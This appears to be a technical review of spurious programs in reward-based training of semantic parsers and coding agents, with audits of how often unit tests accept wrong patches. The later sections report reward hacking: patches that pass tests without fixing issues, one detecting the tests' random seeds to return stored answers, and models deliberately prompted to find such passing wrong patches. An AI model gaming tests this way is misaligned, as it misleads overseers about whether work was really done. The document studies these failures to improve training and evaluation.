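Zhu and Choi lowered the reward for a refuted query from 1 to 0.8, rather than to 0, because the tool can be wrong. But this has a limited effect if advantages are calculated as in GRPO. Suppose a group of 16 contains eight correct queries, four refuted ones and four that fail. The advantages are then +0.73, +0.24 and −1.70, so the update still reinforces the refuted queries, though only a third as much as the correct ones. If a group contains only refuted and failing queries, the reduction has no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and rewards of 0.8 and 0 therefore give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

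The new reward raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on two corrected versions of the BIRD benchmark. It also included penalties for ignoring the background information supplied with a question. Zhu and Choi did not test the two changes separately, so it is unknown how much the equivalence check contributed.

The reference queries were a bigger problem. Experts who checked about 2,500 training questions from BIRD had to correct 52.1% of the reference queries. Many of the originals counted duplicates that they should have ignored, and a model trained on the uncorrected data handled duplicates properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. Adding databases doesn't help, because a query that repeats the reference query's mistake matches it on every database, while a correct query is more likely to fail as the number of databases grows.

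Errors that sometimes change the result are easier to unlearn than those that never do. In *Reward Blindness*, Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated GRPO training with an error that initially affected 20% of queries. The rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps when the error never changed the output, but it fell to 5.4% within 500 steps when the error changed the output in 30% of cases. This agrees with the earlier point that other tasks can correct a mistake. However, many of the errors that concern Nair and colleagues, such as reading an unnecessary table, only make a query inefficient, and a slow query that is always right is not spurious.

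### Hidden copies of the database

Rai and colleagues built the detection into the reward. Their model answers questions about a synthetic shop and can explore one database, but the reward also depends on its query's results on altered copies hidden from the model. In one example, the model must find how many customers bought groceries in 2025, but its query counts orders. Every buyer in the original database placed one order, so both counts are 10. In an altered copy, some customers ordered more than once, and the query returns 15 instead of the correct 12.

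Each copy adds or removes rows in the part of the database that the question concerns, but still follows the rules of the business. Some copies change the right answer, for instance by adding customers. Others leave it unchanged but add rows that a faulty query would count, such as cancelled orders.

Before training, Rai and colleagues tested the reward on 1,814 queries with realistic bugs and 2,847 correct ones. When the reward required a match only on the original database, it accepted 29.5% of the buggy queries. Also requiring a match on two randomly chosen copies reduced this to 16.8% without rejecting any correct queries. Choosing the copies with knowledge of the bugs reduced it to 1.5%.

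A larger database worked better than random copies at catching accidental successes. Only 7.8% of the buggy queries passed on a single database with 150 customers, as many as in the original and two copies combined. But every query with the answer copied in as a constant also passed, because the model can look up the answer in the database it explores. Running the queries on hidden copies with different answers catches this exploit.

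Rai and colleagues then trained their small model with GRPO, using either the single-database reward or a reward proportional to the share of copies matched. They ran each version with three random seeds. They counted a query as correct only if it was right on the original database and four new copies. Before GRPO training, the model answered 9.4% of the test questions correctly.

| Seed | Single database | Hidden copies | Difference |
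|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 points |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 |
| Average | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 |

The stricter reward did not produce a better model. The differences between seeds were too large to show that it produced a worse one either, and its 1.6-point lead on Spider was also within the noise. Rai and colleagues think the stricter reward didn't help mainly because the two rewards rarely differed. Most queries in training were correct, and the rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of them.

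They also tried voting on one of the trained models. Choosing the most common answer among eight attempts raised accuracy from 13.9% to 16.9%, but comparing the attempts on five databases worked no better than comparing them on one. Wrong queries may often have given matching answers on the other databases too. In a sample of 48 wrong attempts from three models, 11 confused the order date with the payment date.

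The rewards differed much more in a further experiment with 36 hard training questions. On these, 89% of the starting model's accepted queries were wrong on a hidden copy. Under the single-database reward, the share of all attempts that passed by accident rose from 58.8% to 72.9% during training. When the reward required a match on every copy, the share barely changed, from 52.9% to 53.3%. The hidden copies seem to have stopped training from making spurious queries more common, although each figure comes from a single run. But withholding reward from spurious queries does not help the model find correct ones, and accuracy on the test questions still fell from 9.4% to 6.3%, compared with 7.1% under the single-database reward.

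## Training signals that use more than the program's output

Hidden copies of a database catch spurious queries only if a reference query supplies the right output for each copy. Most older parsers were trained with only one answer per question. A reward computed from that answer alone cannot distinguish a correct program from a spurious one, so training needs other information, such as the words of the question, the programs written for similar questions, or more worlds in which to test the same sentence.

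The same information can also help with search, because an outcome-only reward gives no credit for a program that is almost correct. In an example from Nair and colleagues, a query that has the right structure but filters for "Female" where the database stores "F" gets no more reward than a nonsensical one.

### One sentence, four images

*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) uses the true-or-false statements of NLVR. Each of the 3,163 training sentences comes with four images, and a program gets a reward of 1 only if it is right on all four. This lowers the chance of accidental success from 1/2 to 1/16.

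A parser trained with a separate reward for each image was right on 58.2% of the development examples, only slightly better than the 55.3% it would have scored by answering "true" every time. With the four-image reward, it was right on 85.7%.

But a stricter reward is harder to obtain, so an untrained parser may receive almost no reward to learn from. The parser reached only 53.2% when trained with the four-image reward and RANDOMER, Guu and colleagues' combination of noisy search and smoothed weights.

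Goldman and colleagues solved this by letting similar sentences share the abstract form of a program. They wrote a lexicon of 25 entries, each linking a word to a program token, and sorted the entries into seven groups such as colours, shapes and numbers. Replacing each listed word with the name of its group turns "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" into a pattern with slots for a quantifier, a number, a colour and a shape. "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" has the same pattern, and its correct program has the same abstract form. About 200 patterns cover half of the training sentences.

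The parser used these patterns in two ways:

1. Before reward training, the researchers wrote abstract programs by hand for 106 patterns and filled the slots with random words. This gave 6,158 sentences with programs, which they used for ordinary supervised training.
2. During reward training, a cache recorded the abstract programs that the parser had tried for each pattern, with their average reward. For a new sentence with the same pattern, the search took the ten best programs from the cache, filled in the words of the new sentence and added the results to its candidates. It also added the beginnings of these programs to the beam at every step, so that it could complete them differently.

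The average reward exposes spurious programs. If 20 sentences share a pattern, the correct abstract program earns the reward for all 20 and averages 1, while a program that is right only by chance averages about 1/16. Updates from many tasks can have a similar effect in ordinary training, but only if the parser treats the tasks as alike. Here the lexicon determines in advance which tasks are alike.

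Goldman and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure their effect on the development set:

| Version | Right on one image (%) | Right on all four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.7 | 67.4 |
| Cache supplies only complete programs | 82.3 | 62.2 |
| No cache | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| No generated sentences | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| Neither, but supervised training on sentences that fit the 106 patterns | 58.2 | 17.6 |
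| One-image reward | 58.2 | 11.2 |
| No supervised training and no cache (RANDOMER) | 53.2 | 7.1 |

A parser trained only on the generated sentences scored 77.7% and 52.4%. The version without the cache did about as well, so reward training contributed little until the cache was added.

The full system was right on 82.5% of the hidden test set, 14.7 points better than the previous best system, a classifier that used no hand-written programs. Part of the gain therefore comes from the extra annotation. Smoothing the gradient weights with β = 0.5 helped slightly, but adding random noise to the beam search did not.

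The method needs a domain with few kinds of objects, where each word nearly always means the same thing. Goldman and colleagues recommend it for closed domains such as calendars and restaurant bookings. A lexicon of 25 entries would cover little of the vocabulary in WikiTableQuestions, where new tables bring new column names.

Even in NLVR, researchers can disagree about what a sentence means. Goldman and colleagues list it as an error when their parser reads "there are 2" as "exactly 2" instead of "at least 2", but Lee and colleagues labelled the "at least" program for "There are 2 black blocks" as spurious.

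### Comparing the program with the question's words

*Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* uses much less outside knowledge. Its example pairs a table of rugby players with the question "what nation scored the most points". The correct program selects the nation where Points is largest, while a spurious one selects the nation where Index, the row number, is smallest. Both return England, but only the correct program uses the Points column.

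The method gives each program a critique score, which is the sum of two parts. One part is the share of the program's tokens, leaving out keywords such as Select, that also occur in the question. The other is the number of matches with a list of 40 pairs, each of which links an English word to an operation, such as "most" to Max. If b(z) is the probability of choosing program z during the search, the shaped probability is

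p(z) ∝ b(z) × exp(η × critique(z))

where η expresses how much to trust the critique. The researchers set it to 5.

In the example, "Nation" and "Points" both occur in the question and "most" matches Max, so the correct program scores 2. The program that uses Index scores 1/2, because only "Nation" occurs in the question. The difference of 1.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the correct program by e^7.5, or about 1,800. If the parser's odds were 100 to 1 in favour of the Index program, the search's odds would be about 18 to 1 in favour of the correct one.

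Without shaping, the search ranks programs by how closely their answers match the correct one and breaks ties by the parser's own score. Programs with the right answer all tie, so the parser learns from whichever one it already scores highest, which repeats the exploration loop. Shaping also uses the critique to break ties.

How much this helps depends on how the parser learns from the programs it finds. The researchers write the common update rules in one form:

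update = Σ w(z) [∇s(z) − Σ c(z′) ∇s(z′)]

The outer sum is over the programs from the search, and s(z) is the parser's score for program z. The weight w(z) determines how strongly the update raises that score, and the competing distribution c determines which programs' scores it lowers. If c equals the parser's probabilities, the bracket is ∇log p(z), the gradient that REINFORCE and MML use.

Margin-based methods take the highest-scoring rewarded program as a reference and require its score to exceed that of every program with a lower reward by at least the difference in reward. Maximum margin reward lowers the score of only the program that violates this margin the most. A variant called MAVER lowers the scores of all the programs that violate it.

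They tested these updates on SQA, a set of 17,553 questions about tables, grouped into short sequences. The last two columns show the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Update | Programs it raises | Programs it lowers | No shaping | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | One sampled program, if rewarded | All, by probability | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| MML | All rewarded, by probability | All, by probability | 31.0 | 32.3 |
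| Equal weights (β = 0) | All rewarded, equally | All, by probability | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Single program (β = ∞) | Highest-scoring rewarded | All, by probability | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| Maximum margin reward | Highest-scoring rewarded | Worst violator | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| MAVER | Highest-scoring rewarded | All violators, equally | 43.7 | 49.7 |

Shaping improved the updates that commit to a single program by 3.6 to 6.0 points but made little difference to MML and equal weights. The researchers had expected this, because committing to one program helps only if the search usually finds the right one.

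Committing to one program did better even without shaping, which is more surprising because Guu and colleagues had found equal weights helpful in Scene, where spurious programs are especially common. One possible explanation, which the experiments do not test, is that when most of the rewarded programs are spurious, spreading the weight gives most of it to them, whereas picking one program is sometimes right.

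The best result was 5.0 points above the previous best system's 44.7%. The new parser also had extra features and operations, but these cannot account for the gain, because the parser scored 43.2% when trained with maximum margin reward and no shaping.

After training with MAVER, the top program was spurious for 53 of 100 training questions without shaping and for 23 with shaping. For example, when asked which teams had more than 21 losses, the parser trained without shaping selected the team whose losses equalled the value in row 15, while the parser trained with shaping compared losses with 21.

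Word matching fails when the correct program uses words that are not in the question. For example, the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" contains neither "Index" nor "Time", so the correct program and the largest-time program get the same critique score. A correct program can also score lower than a spurious one whose column name appears in the question.

This may be why the critique worked better as a guide for training than as a permanent part of the parser. When the researchers built it into the model, accuracy on the development questions fell from 44.1% to 37.1%. They suspect that such a strong prior hinders generalisation.

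### A reward learned from validation questions

Agarwal and colleagues also compared programs with the question, but their method, Meta Reward Learning (MeRL), learns how much weight to give each kind of match. MeRL needs a varied set of rewarded programs to choose from, so they first improved the search for programs.

Their argument uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result depends on the order of the two distributions. Let π be the parser's distribution and π* a target that divides the probability equally among all rewarded programs. The two directions are

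KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / π(z)]

KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(z) log [π(z) / π*(z)]

Suppose the parser gives the only two rewarded programs probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The first divergence is 1.61 and the second is 0.64. As the smaller probability falls towards zero, the first divergence grows without limit, but the second never exceeds 0.69.

Minimising KL(π* ‖ π) forces the parser to keep some probability on every rewarded program, which researchers call mode covering. Training with equal weight on all stored programs has this effect. Minimising KL(π ‖ π*) allows the parser to settle on one program, which they call mode seeking. Maximising the expected reward also allows this.

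Agarwal and colleagues first trained with equal weights to collect as many rewarded programs as possible, spurious or not. They then added these programs to the memory buffer of MAPO, which maximises the expected reward, and called the combination MAPOX.

MeRL then replaces the reward of 1 with a finer one:

R_φ(z) = R(z) × Σ φᵢ fᵢ(z)

Each fᵢ is a feature of the program, and the weight φᵢ determines how much that feature counts. The 11 features for the table questions measure things like how many of the question's names and numbers the program uses, how well its columns match the question's words, and how long it is. A program with the wrong answer still gets 0.

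Two nested loops train the parser and the weights together:

1. The method takes a batch of training questions and a batch of validation questions. It generates programs for both and stores those that earn the ordinary reward.
2. In the inner loop, the parser takes one gradient step on the training questions, using the finer reward.
3. In the outer loop, the method measures the updated parser's expected ordinary reward on the validation questions. It then calculates how a small change in each φᵢ would have altered the parser's step and, through it, this validation result.
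4. It adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the result, keeps the updated parser and starts again.

The outer loop gives a feature more weight if training the parser on programs that have it also raises the reward on the validation questions, as the derivative in step 3 shows. Training on a program that succeeded through a coincidence in one table usually doesn't help the parser with other tables.

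The researchers also tried a simpler version that uses Bayesian optimisation. It trains a parser with each of several hundred settings of the weights, using the earlier results to choose the next setting. This version can optimise the final accuracy directly, but it needs much more computation, and the weights stay fixed while a parser trains.

A maze experiment isolates the harm that spurious solutions do. The agent receives directions in reverse order and must reach a goal without falling into traps. Search played no role, because the researchers gave every agent a fixed store of successful routes for 300 mazes. For one agent the store held only the correct routes. For the others it also held routes that reached the goal without following the directions. All of them succeeded on about 100% of the training mazes, but not on new ones:

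| Stored routes and reward | Success on new mazes (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct routes only | 92.6 |
| Correct and spurious routes, ordinary reward | 69.8 |
| Correct and spurious routes, Bayesian optimisation | 72.3 |
| Correct and spurious routes, MeRL | 74.5 |

The spurious routes cost 22.8 points, and MeRL recovered 4.7 of them, about a fifth.

On table questions, MeRL improved on MAPO by 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions and 2.4 points on WikiSQL. The wider search accounts for part of this. These figures are average test accuracies over five runs:

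| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPOX (wider search) | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with Bayesian optimisation | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

The learned reward itself therefore added 0.8 points on WikiTableQuestions and 0.6 on WikiSQL, where three quarters of the overall gain came from finding more programs. Using the features only to re-rank the trained parser's programs lowered accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by 3.0 points, or raised it by 0.2 if the ranking also used the parser's probabilities.

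Some improvements do not show up in these scores. For the question "What tree is the most dense in India?", the MAPO parser picked the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to grow in India, while the MeRL parser first selected the trees in India. For a question about how many languages had at least 20,000 speakers, MAPO counted only those with more than 20,000. Both parsers answered both questions correctly, so they scored the same.

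### Translating the same phrase the same way

Training can also compare a sentence's program with the programs for related sentences. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) pairs NLVR sentences that share a phrase. For instance, the programs for "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" should both contain `yellow(above(black))`. A spurious program for one sentence is unlikely to share that part with a program for the other.

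To reward such agreement, the method has to know which part of a program comes from the phrase. The parser has an attention mechanism, which spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the sentence each time it chooses a program token. The method works as follows:

1. It assigns a program token to the phrase if at least 0.6 of the attention was on the phrase's words.
2. It generates programs for the related sentence and keeps those that are right on all four of that sentence's images.
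3. It compares the two sets of tokens by their F1 score. If one program uses `yellow`, `above` and `black` for the phrase and the other only `yellow`, the score is 0.5.
4. It averages the scores over the related sentence's programs, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the result to the ordinary reward.

This works only if the correct programs translate the phrase in the same way, and in the existing programming language they often did not. "There are items of at least two different colors" became `objColorCountGrtEq(2, allObjs)`, but "There is a box with items of at least two different colors" became `boxExists(memberColorCountGrtEq(2, allBoxes))`. The second program uses a macro, a single operation that counts the colours in each box. Macros make programs shorter and therefore easier to find, but here they would have made the consistency reward favour the wrong programs.

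Gupta and colleagues replaced these macros with a general operation, `boxFilter`, which keeps the boxes whose contents pass a given test. That test can be `objColorCountGrtEq(2)`, the same operation used for the sentence that doesn't mention a box.

The new language helped more than the reward. The table gives the percentage of sentences that the parser got right on all four images.

| System | Development | Public test |
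|---|---|---|
| Earlier parser and language | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| New language | 73.6 | 69.6 |
| New language and consistency reward | 75.9 | 71.0 |

With a shared operation, everything the parser learns about a phrase in one sentence also applies in other sentences, even without an explicit reward for consistency. The researchers found the phrases by hand, in 11 sets, and could pair only 1,420 of the 3,163 training sentences, which may have limited the reward's effect.

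Lee and colleagues later cast doubt on that effect. They enlarged the beam until the search found a program with every operation that a lexicon linked to the sentence's words. With this search, the parser scored 74.0% without the consistency reward and 72.5% with it. The search already used the sentence's words to find better programs, so the reward may have supplied overlapping information.

Consistent translations can also be wrong. If the parser leaves out "above" in both sentences, the two translations still agree. The mistake goes undetected if the programs still give the right answers for all eight images.

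### Rewarding the use of supplied facts

Language models write out their reasoning before the program, so the reward can check that reasoning too. Questions in the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD come with background facts, for example that "sodium-free" means a sodium value of 0. Zhu, Choi and colleagues found that their model sometimes ignored these facts and relied on its own assumptions. In this example, it counted any recipe with a sodium value below 5 as sodium-free. This query would earn full reward on a database with no sodium values between 0 and 5.

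The model had to turn each fact into a condition on the query and check the finished query against every fact before answering, or its reward was reduced by 0.1. Ignoring the facts caused 8 of 33 failures on validation questions before this change and 1 of 23 afterwards. These samples are small, and the penalty depends on whether the model follows the procedure, so a model could in principle write the checks but get them wrong.

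### What the methods need and what validation can miss

The four parser methods replace hand-written programs with information that is easier to obtain but still takes some work. The gains below cannot be compared with one another because the data sets and starting points differ.

| Method | Extra information | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four images and abstract examples | Repeated sentences, 25 lexicon entries, 106 abstract programs | 14.7 points on NLVR | Needs a small, closed domain |
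| Policy shaping | 40 pairs of words and operations | 6.0 points on SQA with MAVER | Correct programs may not share words with the question |
| MeRL | Validation answers, 11 features | 0.8 and 0.6 points beyond wider search | Spurious patterns can also work on validation questions |
| Consistency reward | 1,579 sentence pairs, a suitable language | 1.4 points on the NLVR public test | Two programs can share a mistake |

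MeRL has a weakness in its validation step, which it relies on to tell good features from bad ones. Its outer loop uses the ordinary reward of 0 or 1, computed from stored programs that gave the right answers on the validation questions. Some of these programs are spurious, but the outer loop still counts them as successes.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that the method never trains the parser on the validation questions. The finer reward can improve the validation result only by changing what the parser learns from other questions, so they consider it less susceptible to spurious programs in the validation set. This argument is convincing for isolated coincidences, but less so for a spurious pattern that works in many tables.

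Suppose 100 validation questions ask which country won the most medals of a given colour, and the top-ranked country is the right answer to 80 of them. A parser that always returns this country scores 80. Another parser is learning to sort by the colour named in the question, but it picks the wrong column for 30 questions and gets all 30 wrong, so it scores 70. Validation accuracy is then higher with the features that lead to the spurious rule, even though sorting by the right column every time would score 100. MeRL's learned weights favoured shorter programs as well as matches with the question, and a program that just takes the top row is very short.

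The same problem affects any choice researchers make by output accuracy, such as when to stop training. Stricter validation helps, but four images per sentence is still few. The spurious programs that Lee and colleagues labelled agreed with the majority on about 90% of other images. If the majority is right and the errors are independent, such a program would pass four new images about two-thirds of the time.

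## How often unit tests accept wrong programs

A programming exercise usually comes with several unit tests, rather than the single answer that comes with a table question, and a program earns the reward only if it passes all of them. Requiring four correct verdicts instead of one helped a great deal on NLVR, so a handful of tests should also rule out many more wrong programs than a single answer does, though some wrong programs can still pass every test.

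Suppose an exercise is to find the second-largest distinct number in a list. The model writes the two-line function below, and the first three tests come with the exercise.

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2            # passes
assert second_largest([10, 40, 20, 30]) == 30    # passes
assert second_largest([-5, -1]) == -5            # passes

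assert second_largest([7, 7, 3]) == 3            # fails: returns 7
```

The function sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number. This is a real attempt at the task, and it works whenever the largest number occurs only once. It receives the full reward because none of the three supplied tests repeats the largest number.

Tests for larger tasks come from real software projects. SWE-bench, which most of these collections imitate, pairs a problem report (an "issue") from a public code repository with the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed the problem. The model writes a set of changes to the code (a "patch") without seeing the tests. Some tests must fail before the fix and pass after it, while others must pass both times, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything.

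*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the unit tests in collections of training tasks are checked only against the developers' fix, called the reference fix. The reference fix has to pass the tests, and the original code has to fail them. This check shows that a model can earn the reward, but not that it needs a correct patch to do so.

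### Three ways to audit an accepted program

The simplest audit is to write many more tests for each task and rerun the accepted programs on them. EvalPlus, a 2023 project by Jiawei Liu and colleagues, did this for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. Gupta and Joshi report that with 80 times as many tests, the largest drops in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%.

Extended tests still miss any mistake that their author did not anticipate. They can also reject a correct program, because the expected outputs usually come from a reference solution, which may itself be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are faulty. On MBPP, another set of exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those were wrong.

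A second kind of audit looks at one accepted program at a time and tries to write a test that exposes it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, call this a witness test. It must check something that the task asks for, pass on the reference fix and fail on the accepted program. The list `[7, 7, 3]` provides a witness against `second_largest`. Their tool, TestJack, automates the search with two language-model agents:

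1. The first agent splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the original tests cover.
2. It looks for likely mistakes in the patch, including code that the original tests never run and values copied from the tests.
3. For each suspected mistake it writes a test, then runs the test on both the reference fix and the patch.
4. The second agent compares the test with the task description alone and rejects it if it demands something that the description does not.

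TestJack allows three rounds of writing and checking per program, so it misses mistakes that the agent doesn't suspect or can't demonstrate within those rounds. It can also mark a correct program as wrong when the description is ambiguous. If the exercise had asked for the "second-largest number" without the word "distinct", 7 would be a defensible answer for `[7, 7, 3]`. But a reference solution that removes duplicates would confirm a test that expects 3, and the second agent might read the description the same way.

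People can review the program instead. They are better placed to judge what an ambiguous request meant, but they may overlook a mistake that only shows up when the program runs, and they can't always reach a verdict. PatchDiff, an earlier method, generates tests on which an accepted patch and the reference fix behave differently, and people then decide whether the difference matters. According to Yao and colleagues, reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as wrong, and could not judge most of them.

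Human screening of whole tasks has similar limits. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes how OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having three annotators rate each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping the 500 without major problems. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct patches. OpenAI had asked the original annotators about that fault, but not about tests that accept wrong patches.

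### Shares of programs, tasks and scores

The reported rate depends heavily on whether an audit counts patches or tasks. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, cites two earlier audits of SWE-bench patches. In one, 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the reference fix. In the other, the tests for 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted at least one wrong patch. Because one such patch is enough to count a task, the second figure tends to rise as more patches are tried, even if models rarely write wrong ones.

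The 29.6% comes from PatchDiff and includes harmless differences. Reviewers could confirm that 28.6% of the differing patches they checked were wrong. If those patches were typical, about 8.5% of all accepted patches are certainly wrong (29.6% × 28.6%).

Yao and colleagues found a similar figure with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran it twice on each Verified task and found a witness against 7.6% of the attempts that passed. The table also shows their results for SWE-bench Pro, a collection of longer tasks, and DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch. The totals also include two smaller benchmarks.

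| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| All five | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6%, 33.2% |

These were ordinary attempts at the tasks, and nobody had told the models to look for weak tests. The overall rate of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the refuted attempts.

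Another audit of DeepSWE found a much lower error rate than Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked 1,344 passing patches by a stricter rule and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits used different models and attempts, but the way they judged patches seems to explain more of the gap. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference on something the instructions mention, which is close to Yao and colleagues' figure. Two language models then independently judged these differences and agreed that 47 of the patches were wrong. A final review confirmed 12 of these, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the result as a lower bound. Neither figure is a safe estimate of the error rate on DeepSWE until people judge a sample of these differences.

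### Wrong patches in training data

Rajan also audited patches that had already served as training data. One set came from the 5,016 agent attempts used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code. Attempts were included only if their patches passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward. A second set came from R2E-Gym, which takes its tasks from the history of real projects.

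Rajan left out patches identical to the reference fix. For the others, a language model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which inputs the issue described. The same model then judged the patches that differed from the reference fix on a described input.

| Accepted patches | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the reference fix | 873 | 485 |
| Different on some input | 60.7% | about 76% |
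| Different on an input the issue describes | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Judged wrong | 6.9% | 5.4% |

Most differences in behaviour were harmless or fell outside what the issue described. Many involved details such as ordering or formatting. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases, the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

The wrong patches included one that loaded 400 of 589 modules and one that set a cookie for every subdomain despite a setting that should have prevented this. A few exploited the tests, including one that checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. No person labelled any of these cases. When a second model repeated the SWE-smith review without seeing the first verdicts, 6.4% of the patches were called wrong by both models and 10.5% by at least one.

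### What a deliberate search finds

Deliberate attempts to pass without solving the task expose weak tests much more often. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests that must start passing and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. The model had to propose up to three patches that would pass without fixing the issue.

In the first version of the audit, 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) appeared to accept a wrong patch. A later check found that on three of these tasks the only passing patches were the reference fix or trivial variants of it, which left 11 tasks (22.4%). It is easy to count a correct patch as wrong in this way because the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. When Rajan hid the reference fix from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its supposedly wrong passing patches matched that fix.

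With the original prompt, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the same 49 tasks. On 21.8%, the patch misbehaved on an input that the issue describes. The tests were the same for both attackers, so such a rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. On R2E-Gym, where Rajan used Sonnet 4, the tests for between two and four of 16 usable tasks accepted a wrong patch.

These figures are shares of tasks with a weakness that someone could find. The 5.4% figure for wrong R2E-Gym patches in the training data is a share of accepted attempts, so it is unsurprisingly lower. Reinforcement learning lies somewhere between the two situations. The model isn't told to cheat, but it makes many attempts at each task, and training reinforces whatever passes.

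Tests can still accept wrong programs after people have carefully repaired the tasks. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks before the second version of SWE-bench Pro was released. Rajan attacked 100 of its tasks and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them. One of these patches handled the tested queries with a table of 16 entries.

### The SWE-Gym audit

Zhang and colleagues tested whether cleaner training tasks produce a better model. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks from Python repositories, for both kinds of error.

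To look for wrong accepted patches, they had a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 512 already audited tasks eight times. It produced at least one passing patch on 432 of them, and 1,854 distinct passing patches in all. Each patch then went through the following check:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately labelled it correct, incorrect or uncertain without seeing the tests or the reference fix.
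2. A model that called the patch incorrect wrote a script to demonstrate the mistake.
3. The researchers ran the script on the original code, the reference fix and the patch. They counted a false positive only if both models had called the patch incorrect and the script gave the same output for the first two but a different one for the patch.

By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were false positives. They occurred in 224 tasks, or 52% of the tasks with a passing patch. One false positive passed every test but ignored an option called `into`. False positives made up between 19% and 36% of the accepted patches at every level of difficulty.

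This is almost four times Rajan's 6.9%, but the two audits counted different mistakes. Rajan counted only patches that misbehave on something the issue describes, where the original code usually misbehaves too. Zhang and colleagues counted only misbehavior in cases where the original code behaves the same as the reference fix, so they found patches that break something that used to work but missed patches that merely fail to fix the whole problem.

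The 26.1% could be too high or too low. Two of the researchers examined 15 of the false positives without seeing the verdicts. One judged 10 of the patches wrong, and the other judged 12 wrong. At that rate, between 17% and 21% of the accepted patches would be false positives by human judgment, though 15 is a small sample. The rate could also be higher than 26.1%, because for another 37.3% of the patches, the models either did not agree that the patch was correct or could not demonstrate a mistake.

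The researchers then turned the scripts into new tests. They kept a test only if it passed for the reference fix and for every accepted patch that was not a false positive. The resulting 493 tests covered 143 tasks and rejected 264 of the 484 false positives. The other 81 affected tasks got no new tests, usually because every accepted patch except the reference fix was wrong, so there was no other correct patch to check whether a new test was fair.

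To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks. They used three random seeds for each set and tested the models on tasks from other repositories. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that passed.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
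| Original tasks, minus those the model never solved | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with the new tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks improved the model by 2.4 and 2.7 points more than training on the original ones, but the gain had little to do with spurious programs. The audit had removed or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct patches, a fault found in 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged. Adding the new tests to catch wrong patches changed the results by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the differences between seeds.

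The model hardly adapted to the new tests. Training with them raised the pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points in the two runs the researchers could compare. The model's reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than that of the model trained without the new tests, but the other model's reward fell by about the same amount when the researchers graded its patches with the new tests.

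This is weak evidence that spurious programs are harmless. The new tests caught only about a quarter of the false positives during training, so the rest still earned the reward. The benchmarks use their original tests, which also accept wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer spurious programs might not have scored any higher. Zhang and colleagues mention one study with a different result, Arctic-SWE, which reports a gain from stricter tests on 4,889 tasks whose tests were known to be too loose. Each Arctic-SWE result comes from a single run.

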